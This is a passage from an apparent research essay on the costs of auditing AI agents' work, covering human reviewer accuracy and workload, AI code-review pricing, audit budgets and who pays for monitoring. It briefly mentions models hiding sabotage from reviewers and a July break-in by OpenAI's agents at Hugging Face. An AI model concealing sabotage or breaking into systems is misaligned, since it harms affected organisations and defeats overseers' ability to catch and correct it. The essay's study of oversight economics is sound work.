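With a = 70% and Y = 78%, reviewers who are right 90% of the time need to see 40% of cases, while those who are right 80% of the time need to see 80%. *READY or Not* (2026) found a similar sensitivity when it tested rules for sending the work of business agents to people. Lowering only the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80%, with the agents' performance unchanged, raised the average share of cases under review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 rules sent every case to a person.

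Measuring reviewers' performance is therefore better than assuming it is good. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and tracking how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how many planted errors they catch. When the load is too high, the company can add reviewers or pause low-priority agents. The paper also suggests giving people plenty of time to judge some past cases, then comparing their verdicts with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. That would give a company two points on its human d(r) curve.

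### How much reviewing people can do

At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If reviewers got a typical mix, each had roughly three and a half times as many lines to read. Late in the study, the firm began merging some changes with AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues conclude that the firm kept pace by having some changes bypass its human reviewers, who did not get faster. They advise companies to set targets for how much code is reviewed and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can merge without a human reviewer.

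AI companies have even more agent work per person. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than total human labour. Researchers who did nothing but review would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

Random deep audits fit this schedule much better than full coverage. Auditing 1% of the agents' hours, with three hours of human work on each, would take each researcher about 45 minutes a day, which is a lot to ask but possible.

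Researchers already look at some of the agents' work. Among tasks that agents completed successfully, over half of those that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But people presumably step in when they notice a problem, so these interventions can't replace random audits.

OpenAI also reports that its median researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. API prices probably overstate what the computing costs OpenAI, but at those prices a 20% audit budget would be $120 a day for the median researcher, enough for just over an hour of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour. For the researcher at the 90th percentile, it would be $1,400, or 14 hours. That would pay for almost two full-time reviewers, if OpenAI could find people qualified to check frontier AI research.

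### What an AI code review costs

Automated review is the obvious alternative, and its published prices vary widely. Bugbot is an AI reviewer from the company behind the Cursor code editor. Cursor's *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026) gives an average price of $1.00 to $1.50 per review, while Anthropic charges $15 to $25 for Code Review. Anthropic also sells a separate deep review, Ultrareview, which it says typically costs $5 to $25 and takes 5 to 15 minutes. Ultrareview runs in a cloud sandbox and independently reproduces every finding before reporting it.

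The spending data from He and colleagues give a better estimate of r than the earlier figure of about 6. In April 2026, developers at the firm averaged $856 of Claude Code use and about 44 pull requests, or roughly $19 per pull request. The two averages come from slightly different samples, and the spending leaves out other AI tools. On these figures, r is about 1 for a $20 review and between 0.05 and 0.08 for a Bugbot review.

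In July 2025, the developers spent about $1.60 on agents per pull request, so a $20 review would have had an r of about 12. The ratio has fallen since then entirely because the agents now cost more than ten times as much per pull request.

At this firm, a 20% audit budget would be about $171 per developer per month, enough for a $20 review of eight or nine of the 44 pull requests. Or the firm could run Bugbot on all 44 for $44 to $66 and still afford $20 reviews of the five or six changes that looked riskiest.

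Whether the more expensive reviews are worth it depends on d, which no vendor publishes. Cursor's *Bugbot Effort Levels* comes closest, reporting that Bugbot finds 0.7 bugs per run at its default effort and 0.95 at high effort, about 36% more. A team with a fixed budget that can't review everything should choose high effort only if it costs less than 36% more, but Cursor doesn't state the price. If high effort doubled the price to about $2.50, a team that already reviews every change would pay about $5 for each additional bug found, far less than an engineer would charge to look for it.

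Customers can also tell Bugbot in ordinary language when to use high effort. Anthropic's service automatically assigns more agents to large or complex changes. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the service finds problems in 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 problems, and in 31% of those with under 50 changed lines.

Anthropic built the service after its engineers' code output grew by 200% in a year and human review became a bottleneck. The share of its pull requests with substantive review comments has since risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The low rate suggests few false alarms, though engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Neither figure counts the bugs the reviewer missed. All these products look mainly for ordinary mistakes, and their yields could be much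 lower for sabotage that a model tried to hide.

### Falling prices and growing volume

AI audits are getting cheaper. Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026) report that with the new version of Bugbot, an AI code reviewer, each review costs 22% less and finds 10% more bugs, so each bug costs about 29% less to find. These are the vendor's own figures.

Cheaper computing doesn't by itself reduce the overhead, however. If the price of running a model halves, acting and auditing both cost half as much, and r stays the same. The overhead falls only if efficiency improves faster for auditing than for acting. But cheaper computing does lower the cost of an audit relative to the value of the work. Suppose a pull request saves half a day of an engineer's time, worth $400, and costs $19 in agent compute. A $20 review roughly doubles the compute bill but costs only 5% of the value of the time saved. A company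 that sets its audit budget as a share of that value can afford much deeper audits than one that considers only its compute bill.

Sharing audit results also helps, because customers of one vendor use the same model. If a vendor audited ten sessions from each of 1,000 customers and found nothing, the 10,000 clean audits would give all of them an upper bound of 0.03% on the problem rate. A team with 200 sessions a month would need more than four years to audit that many of its own. At $20 per audit, the shared audits would cost $200 per customer. The bound is an average, so it could hide a problem that affects only one customer. Some customers also can't take part, because Anthropic, for example, doesn't offer Code Review or Ultrareview to organisations with zero data retention.

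The outlook is worse for audits that need people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts raise the cost of verifying the result. In the model, companies deploy agents without verification because they would lose the savings if they waited for people to check the work. For some tasks, people could still verify the result, but doing so would no longer be worth the price.

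This harms some uses of audits more than others. Suppose the cost of each action halves and the number of actions doubles. Total spending on actions stays the same, so an audit budget of 20% of that spending still pays for the same number of human audits. A random sample of that size estimates the rate of bad actions as precisely as before. But it catches only half as large a share of the bad actions, and an upper bound of 0.03% on their rate now allows for twice as many of them.

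Audits also face pressure inside AI companies, where they compete with other uses for computing power. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments in August, the computing it allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop, which OpenAI reads as consistent with researchers switching models. If a company requires expensive audits for only one model, some work may likewise move to models with lighter checks, which would save money but reduce oversight.

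### Who pays for the audits

OpenAI is absorbing the cost of monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers. The company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, The Next Web reports, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. If customers can't tell a well-monitored model from a poorly monitored one, a competitor that skips monitoring can charge less or train more models.

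Buyers of code review pay for their own audits, and how they are billed affects how many they run. Cursor's Bugbot used to cost $40 per user per month. Teams had no reason to skip a review because it cost them nothing extra, but Cursor had a reason to keep each review cheap. Charging per use let Cursor offer deeper reviews to anyone willing to pay, but teams now save money whenever they skip one. In *The new usage-based Bugbot pricing punishes iterative workflows and power users*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one customer reports turning Bugbot off because the bill didn't show which charges belonged to which pull requests. That is a single complaint, but a manager will find it easy to cut audits when their cost can't be connected to anything they found.

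Other pricing rules have similar effects. Anthropic's customers can have every push (upload of new changes) reviewed, which multiplies the cost by the number of pushes. In June, GitHub (2026) began charging separately for the model that does each AI review and the machines it runs on. According to GitHub's *How model pricing works*, GitHub doesn't disclose which model does the review, so customers can't work out the price beforehand. Reviews and other AI features use the same kind of credits, so a busy month of coding can leave fewer for checking the code. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises* adds that the service doesn't automatically switch to a cheaper model when a budget runs out. Such a switch would often help audits, since a shallow check of the remaining changes would catch the obvious flaws.

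Srikumar and Nguyen complain that engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently determine what companies monitor. They compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors. They want companies to monitor an agent that checks loan applications much more heavily than one that summarises meetings. Companies also have to pay to store and process the logs. If a bank uses agents from several suppliers, the records may be held by firms that don't share them.

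Even a company that budgets by risk may count only the risk to itself. Suppose audits costing $2 million a year would prevent $5 million of expected damage, of which $4.5 million would fall on other organisations. The audits are worth having, but the company that pays for them loses $1.5 million. It would fund them if it were liable for the whole $5 million, or if a regulator required both it and its competitors to run them. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, but had no say in how much OpenAI spent on monitoring them.
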